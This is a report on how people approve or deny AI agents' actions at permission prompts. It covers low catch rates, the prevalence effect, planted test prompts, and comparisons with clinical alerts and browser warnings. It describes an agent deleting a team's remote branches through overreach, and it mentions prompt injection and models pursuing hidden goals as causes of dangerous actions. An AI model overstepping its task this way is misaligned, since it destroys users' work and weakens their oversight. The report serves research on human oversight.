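# Error-proofing the interfaces people use to approve AI agents' actions

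## What an approval prompt does and how it can fail

An approval prompt asks a person to allow or deny an action that an AI agent is about to take. It shows the action, or a description of it, and the agent can't proceed until the person answers. The prompt is meant to keep a human in charge of what the software does. In tests, though, people allowed many of the actions it is meant to stop, and in some conditions most of them. Error-proofing such an interface means designing it so that people rarely allow a dangerous action by reflex or misjudgment, while safe actions, which make up nearly all requests, stay easy to approve.

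An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It pursues a goal the user states in ordinary words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI's capabilities and risks, lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the tools that developers give agents. In each use of a tool, known as a tool call, the model writes the name of an operation and its details (send this email to that address, delete this file), and a separate program, the host application, carries it out. Many products connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for listing and calling tools.

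Approval happens after the model writes a tool call and before the host executes it. A program running at this point can inspect every call and apply permission rules before passing it on, as Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The host holds the call, displays it and waits for the user's decision. If the user allows it, the tool runs and the result goes back to the model, which then picks its next step. If the user denies it, the model receives the refusal and carries on. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents are designed to then look for another path, so a denial may only lead to another prompt. The Model Context Protocol recommends confirmation prompts and a human who can deny any tool call, but it uses the word "SHOULD", which in standards does not make them a requirement.

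Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project, and copies of it can exist both on the developer's own machine and on a remote server that the whole team shares. The agent lists the branches on the server and proposes a command to delete those whose names fit a pattern. But the developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and a colleague may have unfinished work on the server. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the real incident behind this example. It cites an entry in the company's internal log of ag
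misbehavior in which an agent deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction.

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and help in ways the user would not approve. It may misunderstand what the action affects. An attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent read. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said at the time that it did not see this in practice. The branch deletion is a case of overreach, an action that goes beyond the task the user gave. It can happen without an attacker or a hidden goal, and at the prompt it looks like ordinary helpful work.

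### The forms that approval takes

The most familiar form of approval is asking the user about each action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval during a run, mostly for single commands or calls. Some prompts ask little more than whether to allow the action, many show the raw command, and some prompts for file edits show the changes in full. Many products offer an "always allow" button alongside yes and no, and at least one lets the user edit the action before it runs.

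That extra button turns an answer into a standing rule, which is a user's advance decision to allow, ask about or never permit a type of action. Users can also write such rules in a settings screen before the agent starts. Only "allow" and "never" rules settle anything in advance, because an "ask" rule, as Yan notes, prompts the user for every action it covers.

An interface can also ask the user to approve a whole plan before the agent carries it out. In the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent reads files and drafts a proposal, and in most sessions edits stay blocked until the user accepts it, according to the *permission modes* page of the product's documentation. The choices include "Yes, and use auto mode" and "Yes, manually approve edits", so the user approves the plan and also chooses who will review the actions that follow. A plan to "remove branches merged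 more than 90 days ago" would be easier to read than a command, but it wouldn't specify whether to remove the server's copies too.

In the remaining form, an automated reviewer (a model) allows or blocks the agent's actions in the person's place. Products combine all of these forms with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, in its usual setting reads and edits files and runs commands freely inside the working folder, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs commands that need the network.

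*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares products with 21 proposed research systems that let individual users set permissions. The systems' designers had three main aims, which were to require little work from the user, give the rules a formal grounding, and enforce them without depending on a model's judgment. Every proposal addressed at least one of these aims, but none fully achieved all three. Only three of the 21 ask the user to approve or deny actions as they come up, whereas most products do.

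For the products, Michael and Roesner did a hands-on walk-through of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In a clean environment, with an account made for the purpose, they gave an agent access to a test Gmail account or a folder where it could take such access, set it a task that needed the access, and repeated the task under each available setting. Then they revoked the permission and checked whether it had really gone. The results fell near two extremes:

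| Agent | What the walk-through found |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | A prompt for every action that a permission covered, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode (a remote browser) | No permission settings for the browser; the agent opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Prompts by default; an optional automated reviewer that covers every tool in the session or none |
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission, but some actions under "Needs approval" ran without a prompt |
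| Claude Cowork (a desktop agent) | Prompts, but no way within the app to revoke folder access from an old session |

The Claude chatbot's behavior is the most difficult of these for anyone designing a prompt, because better wording or buttons can't help when the prompt never appears. With "Needs approval" selected, the chatbot created an email draft without asking, and the researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026.

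The defaults have changed since that walk-through. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the main individual and team plans have started with an automated reviewer since August, and in October the company announced the same default for most Claude apps. Users still get prompts in this mode when an explicit "ask" rule applies, and decisions return to them after repeated blocks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

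### Four outcomes, and two rates that belong together

A prompt has two answers, and the action behind it either is or is not safe and wanted. That makes four outcomes.

| | Safe and wanted | Dangerous or unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| **User allows** | Safe action approved: the work goes on | Unsafe approval: the team's branches disappear |
| **User denies** | Wrongful denial: useful work stops or takes a detour | Dangerous action denied: the branches survive |

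An action's column can depend on information missing from the command, such as what the developer meant. If the developer did mean the branches on the server, the same deletion is safe and wanted, and denying it is a wrongful denial.

Suppose the branch deletion is one of two dangerous prompts in a working day with 200 prompts. Over eight hours, that is a prompt about every two and a half minutes. These numbers are invented but plausible. Anthropic writes of "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of agents at work inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted a user under manual approval. The automated reviewer denied seven of the 720, or about 1%. A denied action was not necessarily dangerous, so this only roughly supports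 the example's two in 200.

A developer who allows everything on that day is right 198 times out of 200, which is 99% accuracy with no wrongful denials, but both dangerous actions are carried out. A developer who denies everything makes no unsafe approvals but gets nothing done. A person can therefore bring either error rate to zero without reading any prompts, so a low rate for one error means little unless the other rate is also known. The overall approval rate doesn't help much either, because a flawless reviewer would approve 99% of this day's prompts, which is more than the 97% that Anthropic reports for Claude Code's users.

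The two rates also have different denominators. The unsafe-approval rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer allows, and the catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer denies. The wrongful-denial rate is the share of safe actions that the reviewer denies. The example has 2 dangerous actions and 198 safe ones a day, so one unsafe approval raises the unsafe-approval rate by fifty percentage points, while one wrongful denial raises the wrongful-denial rate by about half a point.

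Yan's experiment measured both wrongful approvals and wrongful denials. One group of 34 people without software backgrounds had to allow or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for. The group allowed 40.3% of the overreach and denied 5.9% of the required actions. Yan kept the two measures separate because a system could block more overreach simply by blocking more of everything. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) likewise examined 80 volunteers' decisions on both unsafe and legitimate requests.

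The table below shows the expected counts at such rates for the 200-prompt day. The last two rows describe one automated reviewer from Anthropic, first with only a quick, cautious check and then with a slower second check of whatever the first one flagged.

| Reviewer | Unsafe-approval rate | Wrongful-denial rate | Dangerous actions allowed (of 2) | Safe actions denied (of 198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
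| Allows everything | 100% | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| Denies everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 198 |
| Yan's group | 40.3% | 5.9% | 0.8 | 12 |
| Quick check only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 0.1 | 17 |
| Quick check and second look | 17% | 0.4% | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The second look made the automated reviewer approve more unsafe actions, but it also cut needless refusals from seventeen a day to about one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the two dangerous actions are. The table doesn't rank people against machines, because each set of rates comes from different actions. Yan's participants also saw overreach in seven of 18 prompts, and people who see a dangerous request once in a hundred prompts may well do worse.

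### Slips and mistakes

Two developers can allow the branch deletion for different reasons. The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason distinguished slips, in which a person has a sound intention but carries it out wrongly, from mistakes, in which the person does what they intended but the intention was wrong.

In a slip, the developer might already have allowed forty commands that day from git, the program that manages branches. The forty-first prompt appears in the same box, and the developer presses Enter before reading the word "delete". A moment later, they would say that they never wanted the deletion. In a mistake, the developer reads the whole line, sees "delete", and wrongly concludes that the branches are their own stale copies. This is an easy error to make because the usual command for deleting a branch on a server begins with `git push`, which developers also type all day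 to upload their work.

There is evidence of both. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, which is how slips happen. They also sometimes skipped review under time pressure, which is harder to classify because they chose not to look. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and file systems, found 31 that involved prompts showing a command without its effect on the user's files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run, so a person can read the whole command and still misjudge it. Another 80 reports involved automatic approval, and some of those users had switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

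These two failures need different remedies. A clear statement that the command will delete eleven branches on the team's server could help a developer who reads the prompt, but not one who approves it without reading. Requiring developers to type a branch's name before the deletion interrupts reflexive approval, but a developer who believes the branches are local will type the name and still misunderstand what is being deleted. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey-based study of developers, cites earlier research showing that displaying a request does not ensure that people understand it, and that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time.

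Some slips come from the controls. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab leaves plan mode when no prompt is open, but at the prompt that asks the user to accept a plan, it accepts the plan. Anthropic instructs users in its documentation to press Escape first if they want to leave plan mode without accepting. A different key for acceptance would help users who press Shift+Tab there to get out, but a longer description of the plan would not, because they haven't misjudged the plan.

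## Approving without reviewing, and how to measure it

Rubber-stamping means approving an action without judging whether it should be allowed. A developer who presses Enter on 198 safe commands in a day without reviewing them is rubber-stamping, even though the commands do no damage. In a product's records, rubber-stamping looks the same as two other behaviors.

A log records an action as "allowed" when someone approves it without reviewing it, but the same entry can also result from justified trust or from a mistaken review. A developer who runs an agent in a sandbox, on a disposable copy of a project, may judge in advance that none of the agent's actions there need review, and then approve them all. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A developer may also review a request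 carefully and still reach the wrong answer, for example by mistaking the team's branches for their own.

In usage data from Claude Code, trust in the agent is hard to distinguish from fatigue with approval prompts. New users let the agent run without prompts in about 20% of sessions, and the share passes 40% among people with roughly 750 sessions behind them, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, as they would if they had shifted their attention from the prompts to the work itself. But people who were tired of the prompts would turn them off too. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns, based on its interviews, that people may click "allow" repeatedly because of fatigue or a deadline, so a product shouldn't treat those clicks as a request to make the same decision automatically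 next time.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

People often argue that rubber-stamping must be widespread because users approve 97% of prompts, and careful reviewers would deny more than 3%. Anthropic makes a softer version of this argument. It grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex.

The 97% figure is Anthropic's own count for Claude Code (an earlier count gave 93%), and there is little reason to doubt it. It leaves out some people and commands, because about half of active command-line users have written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. If anything, this makes the figure more striking, since the most routine commands and the most permissive users are partly missing from it.

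The trouble is the claim about careful reviewers, which depends on how many requests are dangerous. Let *d* be the dangerous share of prompts, *H* the catch rate and *F* the wrongful-denial rate. Then:

share of prompts denied = *d* × *H* + (1 − *d*) × *F*

If 1% of requests are dangerous, a 97% approval rate could mean that users stop every dangerous request or none of them. Out of 1,000 requests, 10 are dangerous and users deny 30. Those 30 denials could include all 10 dangerous requests and 20 of the 990 safe ones, for a wrongful-denial rate of 2%. They could also all be of safe requests, for a wrongful-denial rate of 3%. If 10% of requests were dangerous, the same approval rate would mean that users approved at least 70 of the 100 dangerous requests, because they denied only 30 requests in total.

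Nobody has a firm figure for *d* in ordinary use, but it is probably closer to 1% than to 10%. To measure how often its automated reviewer blocks harmless work, Anthropic treated 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees as harmless, which makes sense only if dangerous calls are very rare. This is only a partial guide, because many of those calls would never have produced a prompt. At 1%, a flawless reviewer would deny fewer prompts than users already do, so the argument fails, though its conclusion may still be true. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they can say no, but they may reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they think it is dangerous.

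The incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* show that bad approvals happen, but people rarely report the deletions they stopped. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action, as serious as damage to a production system, that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This figure covers only flagged sessions, and nobody can convert it to a catch rate without knowing how many dangerous requests users rejected. Measuring a catch rate requires showing people requests known to be dangerous and counting how many they reject.

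### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In a study it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

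The testers stopped the command 143 times out of 1,053, a catch rate of 13.6%. The other 910 let it through. With a group of this size, chance alone would move the catch rate by only about two percentage points either way. (The company's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.)

The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the two rates come from different people. Habituation could explain the drop, but the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also include more people who click quickly. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether it swapped in the dangerous prompt at random times.

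Claude Code's ordinary users deny about 3% of prompts. If the testers denied harmless prompts at a similar rate (Anthropic doesn't report it), then late in a session they denied the dangerous command barely more often than harmless ones. Early in a session, at least some of them clearly distinguished it from harmless ones.

The 13.6% figure may not hold for developers at their own desks. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and one who noticed the command but approved it because "it's only a test machine" would count as a miss, though that is closer to justified trust than to rubber-stamping. This probably made the catch rate lower than it would be in real work. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to spot than overreach that looks like helpful work, so these features of the study probably raised the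 rate. Nobody knows which influence was larger. A reader can conclude little more than that a catch rate near 90% in real work would be surprising.

Because each tester saw only one planted command, the result also doesn't show whether one tester in seven read every prompt and the rest read none, or everyone read about one prompt in seven. The difference matters for the remedy, since a team could assign risky approvals to its careful readers only in the first case. Several planted commands per person would have distinguished the two cases.

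Anthropic ran the study and published the result, which favors its automated reviewer, in the announcement that made that reviewer the default. This is a good reason to want an outside replication, but a weaker one to doubt the count itself, because the gap is so large.

### The browser game

scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* invited readers to play a 2026 browser game that gave them one minute to tell dangerous commands from benign ones. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, people played it more than 40,000 times and made 409,000 decisions, or about ten per play. Around 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of the threats.

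So players knew what to look for, and about one in three prompts contained a threat. Even then, only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Roughly another 14% caught every threat but blocked more of the safe commands, and some of these players blocked every command. Another 7% approved everything.

Players missed some kinds of threat much more often than others. They missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of those that reached outside the project, for instance to read stored credentials. The command they missed most often, at 64.7%, ran a project script with a familiar, harmless-sounding name. The log just above the prompt showed the script's suspicious contents. Players also blocked many safe commands that looked alarming. For example, 45% of players refused a routine command for clearing out generated files.

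These players mostly did look at the commands and judged them by appearances, since people who click without looking would miss every kind of threat about equally often. The players missed about one in nine of the obviously destructive commands, whereas Anthropic's testers missed six in seven of the "clearly dangerous" ones. The commands and the people differed, so the two rates are only roughly comparable. Still, it seems that many people can recognize an obviously dangerous command when they are looking for one, and that the testers failed mainly because they weren't paying attention or didn't mind what happened on a test machine.

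| Study | How common danger was | What people knew | Dangerous requests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One prompt per session | Someone was evaluating them, but not on what | 86.4% |
| scalex.dev's players | About 34% of commands | The game was to spot threats | About 33% |
| Yan's group | 7 of 18 actions | They were supervising an assistant's simulated day | 40.3% |

Across the three studies, people did worst where dangerous requests were rarest and nobody had warned them. This doesn't prove that rarity was the cause, because the studies differ in many other ways and none of them varied how common dangerous requests were.

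Yan added a step that other studies could copy. After the task, participants saw the actions that had run and marked each as "Fine with it," "Not what I wanted," or "Not sure." Someone who approved an action but later marks it "Not what I wanted" may well not have judged it the first time, while someone who is still fine with it probably did, even if the experimenter disagrees with that judgment.

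### What developers report

Surveys can't measure a catch rate, but they can show how people think they handle prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they did so often or very often for at least one type. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

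Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions carefully. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. In a sample this small, that gap could easily be chance. Approving actions takes a different skill from reviewing code, because the approver has to predict while doing other work what a command will do, rather than go back over something that already exists.

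Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more. The survey can't show whether people heard of problems before or after they began approving without close review, but it gives little support to the idea that hearing about problems is enough to make people read their prompts.

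The researchers point out that approving without close review can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions, so it isn't always rubber-stamping. The respondents also described their habits from memory.

The same caution applies to *Let the Agent Do It?*, which combined 18 interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed, and 20.6% approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all alike and "stopped caring."

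Most respondents (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Yet Anthropic's testers let through six out of seven clearly dangerous commands. Perhaps the testers were unusual, or perhaps survey respondents overstate how careful they are. But saving attention for dangerous requests is also a flawed strategy, because people have to at least glance at every prompt to notice which ones are dangerous.

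### Why rare dangers are easy to miss

People searching for a target among distractors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport officers show the effect too, and their targets are rarer than most in the laboratory. For example, screening finds three or four breast cancers for every 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

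Do people get worse at seeing rare targets, or do they become less willing to say that they see one? Signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, *c*, is how much evidence the person needs before saying "target". In terms of approval prompts, with *H* and *F* again as the catch rate and the wrongful-denial rate:

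*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

A hypothetical reviewer who catches 84% of dangerous requests and wrongly denies 16% of safe ones has a *d′* of about 2 and a *c* of 0. If the reviewer starts demanding more evidence before denying anything, so that *c* rises to 1 while *d′* stays at 2, the catch rate drops to 50% and wrongful denials drop to about 2%. On a day with 2 dangerous requests and 198 safe ones, the reviewer used to make about 32 errors, nearly all of them needless refusals, and now makes about 6. That is an improvement if all errors are equally harmful, but on average one of the six is now an approved dangerous action, which may do far more harm than the 27 needless refusals avoided.

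*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 laboratory comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved toward "nothing there" by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average. The shift was also larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find.

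It is less certain that approval prompts work the same way, because a reviewer sees one request at a time instead of searching a cluttered X-ray. Caruso and colleagues note that rarity can have the opposite effect in laboratory tasks where people classify single items without feedback, because people widen the rare category to include more things. But someone who approves a command does get some feedback, because the agent carries on and nothing seems to go wrong, which is often also the case just after an unsafe approval. Approval prompts therefore probably resemble the conditions that make people readier to say "nothing there", although an experiment would have to confirm this.

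*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes a rival explanation, that searchers mentally disengage more often when there is seldom anything to find. A person with a stricter criterion is still judging and should still stop a flagrant command, whereas someone whose mind is wandering would miss flagrant and subtle commands alike, which is rubber-stamping in the strict sense. The results from Anthropic's testers look more like mind wandering, since the command involved was clearly dangerous.

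### Planted tests at airports and in agents

Airports can measure screeners' attention to rare threats while they work. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. The system also tracks screeners' results, and those in the United States who fall below a set monthly standard must take remedial training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't, and that screeners found the work more engaging. Outsiders can't tell how much the system helps because the performance data are classified.

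Becker and colleagues then tested in the laboratory whether planted targets help people detect the real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls. One block had 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Another had the same mix plus 50 planted targets, either scattered through the block or grouped in the middle. Students received feedback after each trial in the planted set. They found more of the real targets in the block with planted targets, and false alarms stayed rare.

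Only half of the 50 extra trials in the grouped version held a target, but it worked about as well as the scattered version, in which all 50 did. In a later experiment with two possible targets, scattered tests raised the detection of real targets from 68.7% to 74.4%. Detection of the letter that appeared in 80% of the tests rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the letter in the other 20%, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Eye tracking in another of the experiments suggested that the tests helped by drawing people's gaze toward things that resembled the planted target.

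Other attempts have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. That remedy also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image, which is a demanding standard.

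An agent's interface could run a similar test by occasionally showing a dangerous request that the agent never made. It would record the user's answer, run nothing, and then reveal the test. This would measure the catch rate during real work on the user's own projects, which Anthropic's study couldn't do. It would also make danger seem less rare, which is how Becker and colleagues think their tests improved detection.

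Planting tests has serious problems as a way to keep people attentive. The scattered version of the letter search used one test for every five real displays. At that rate, a developer with 200 prompts a day would get 40 more, and the number of prompts is already a large part of what people complain about. Fewer tests might still help, but nobody has shown how few are enough. The tests also helped mainly with targets that resembled them, and dangerous requests vary a great deal. An interface can easily plant an obviously dangerous command, but overreach is harder to plant because it depends on what the user meant. Users might therefore learn to spot the tests without getting better at spotting overreach.

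Planted prompts could also do harm. Clicking "always allow" on one must not create a real standing rule. A user who stops a real attack may dismiss it as another test unless the interface promptly shows which it was. An employer could also use the scores to rank staff, which would give people a reason to deny anything that looked odd, so any such test has to count wrongful denials as well as catches.

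Planted prompts are much more useful as a measuring tool, provided they are used to measure interfaces rather than individuals. Estimating one person's catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 96 planted prompts. At one per working day, that would take more than four months, and the person's habits and the product may have changed by then. A company with 10,000 users could show each of them one planted prompt and estimate the overall catch rate to within about one percentage point. It could then give half of them a redesigned prompt and see whether they catch more.

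## Why people stop noticing alarms and prompts

When people stop reading prompts, researchers usually call it fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* uses "decision fatigue" for users who switch off an agent's prompts, and notes that security researchers use the term "approval fatigue". In hospitals, "alarm fatigue" means that people exposed to many alarms that need no action respond to alarms more slowly or not at all. These terms name the result but don't explain it. It has at least four possible causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

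Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. A developer takes in less of each new prompt without deciding to.

Learned distrust, also called the cry-wolf effect, is closer to a judgment. The developer has found that prompts nearly always concern harmless commands, so spends less effort on them. "Each false alarm reduces the credibility of a warning system," the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote in 1984. *A Week to Remember* (2016), Weinberger and Felt's study of browser warnings, opens with that quotation.

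Tiredness comes from hours of any work, so it would also make the developer worse at reading a prompt they had never seen before. Time pressure can affect someone who is alert and thinks the prompts matter. If the release is due at five o'clock, the developer may click through even the first prompt of the day.

| Cause | What makes responses worse | What should restore them | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
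| Habituation | Similar prompts, again and again | Time away from the prompts, or a new appearance | Fewer prompts, or a look that changes |
| Learned distrust | A low share of prompts that matter | Experience of prompts that do matter | No prompts for harmless actions |
| Tiredness | Long hours | Rest | Breaks, and no risky decisions late in the day |
| Time pressure | A deadline, or an agent that sits idle until the user answers | More time | Other work that continues while a request waits |

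The catch rate among Anthropic's testers fell over a session, which fits habituation, distrust and tiredness about equally well, and perhaps also impatience to finish. A night's rest should help both a tired person and a habituated one, so improvement after rest wouldn't show which was the cause. A prompt with an unfamiliar look is a better test, because it should bring back a habituated person's attention but do little for a tired one. A distrustful person should read it carefully only if the new look suggests that this prompt is more likely to matter.

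### How many prompts are worth reading

Distrust is the easiest of the four causes to put numbers on, because it depends on the share of alarms that are real. Let *p* be the share of all actions that are dangerous. Let *s* be the detection rate, the share of dangerous actions that trigger a prompt, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of safe actions that trigger one. Then:

share of alarms that are real = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

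If an agent asks about everything, *s* and *f* are both 1, so the formula reduces to *p*. On the day with 200 actions, two of the 200 prompts, or 1%, are for dangerous actions.

Now suppose a filter lets most actions run without asking, but prompts for 90% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the safe ones. The developer then gets about 12 prompts a day, 1.8 for dangerous actions and 9.9 for safe ones, so about 15% of the prompts are for dangerous actions. A developer who reads all twelve will see a dangerous action nearly every day.

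The filter's false-alarm rate matters more here than its detection rate because safe actions outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. Perfect detection would raise the share of prompts that involve dangerous actions from 15% to only 17%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 27%. For that share to reach half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

The filter misses about one dangerous action every five working days, and that action runs without anyone being asked. How much this matters depends on how people would have answered. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous actions. If people who had to answer all 200 prompts did the same, users of the filter would prevent as much harm by stopping just over 15% of the dangerous actions it showed them, assuming the actions it misses are no easier for people to catch than the others. Cutting the prompts from 200 to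 12 therefore needs to make people only slightly more attentive to make up for the filter's mistakes.

### Drug alerts in hospitals and clinics

Doctors who prescribe by computer have faced a similar problem for decades. If an order could cause a harmful drug interaction or an allergic reaction, the system shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a review in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. At two large medical centers, the override rate for drug-allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, according to the systematic review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*.

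An override isn't necessarily an error, since the doctor may know that the patient has taken the drug for years without trouble. Neither these figures nor Claude Code's 97% approval rate shows how many responses were wrong.

Ancker and colleagues investigated which kind of fatigue was responsible. They analyzed the records of 112 primary-care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and nearly 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. They could dismiss these alerts, which did not block orders outright. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

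The researchers compared two explanations. One was overload, in which a clinician receives too much information to pick out what is useful. The other was desensitization, in which a clinician responds less to a particular alert the more often they see it. Desensitization is close to habituation, while overload combines distrust and time pressure.

The results favored overload. Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians who had more visits in a year accepted reminders about as often as the others, which is some evidence against plain tiredness, although visits per year is a crude measure of tiredness. To test for desensitization, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and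 then declined for only one of them, a flu shot reminder, and patients seen late in the season had probably had the shot elsewhere.

This doesn't rule out habituation. The health centers had used the same records system since 2003, so clinicians may have stopped noticing its alerts long before the six new ones were added. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The 30% figure comes from comparing clinicians with one another, not the same clinician on quiet and busy visits, so other differences between clinicians could explain part of it.

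When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its later appearances for the same patient, compared with 51.9% when they had first accepted it. For drug alerts the gap was wider, at 99.9% and 58.4%. Much of what looks like fatigue in such records may be people giving the same answer to the same question. Redesigning the alert would not fix that, and it would help more to stop repeating the question.

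Removing useless alerts lowers override rates. In one before-and-after study that Ancker and colleagues describe, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Some of that drop would have happened even if pharmacists read the remaining alerts no more carefully, because removing an alert that everyone overrides lowers the average override rate.

Ancker and colleagues see a similar pattern in research on audible and visual alarms, where people respond poorly to alarms that carry little information when the work is mentally demanding. A possible reason is probability matching, a tendency to respond to a signal about as often as it turns out to matter. If people did this with approval prompts, they would take about 1 in 100 seriously when the agent asks about everything, and about 15 in 100 with the filter.

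### Browser warnings

Browser data give a much better view of how people respond to warnings in ordinary life. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, counted responses to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013. The users had agreed to share usage data but weren't taking part in an experiment. The researchers measured click-through (dismissing the warning and continuing to the page).

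| Warning | Click-through in Firefox | Click-through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may steal passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (the browser can't verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of these six warnings. This was surprising at the time because laboratory studies had suggested that people ignore nearly all warnings. In one such study, more than 40% of participants later said that being in the laboratory had influenced them to click through. Some felt safe there, and some just wanted to finish the task.

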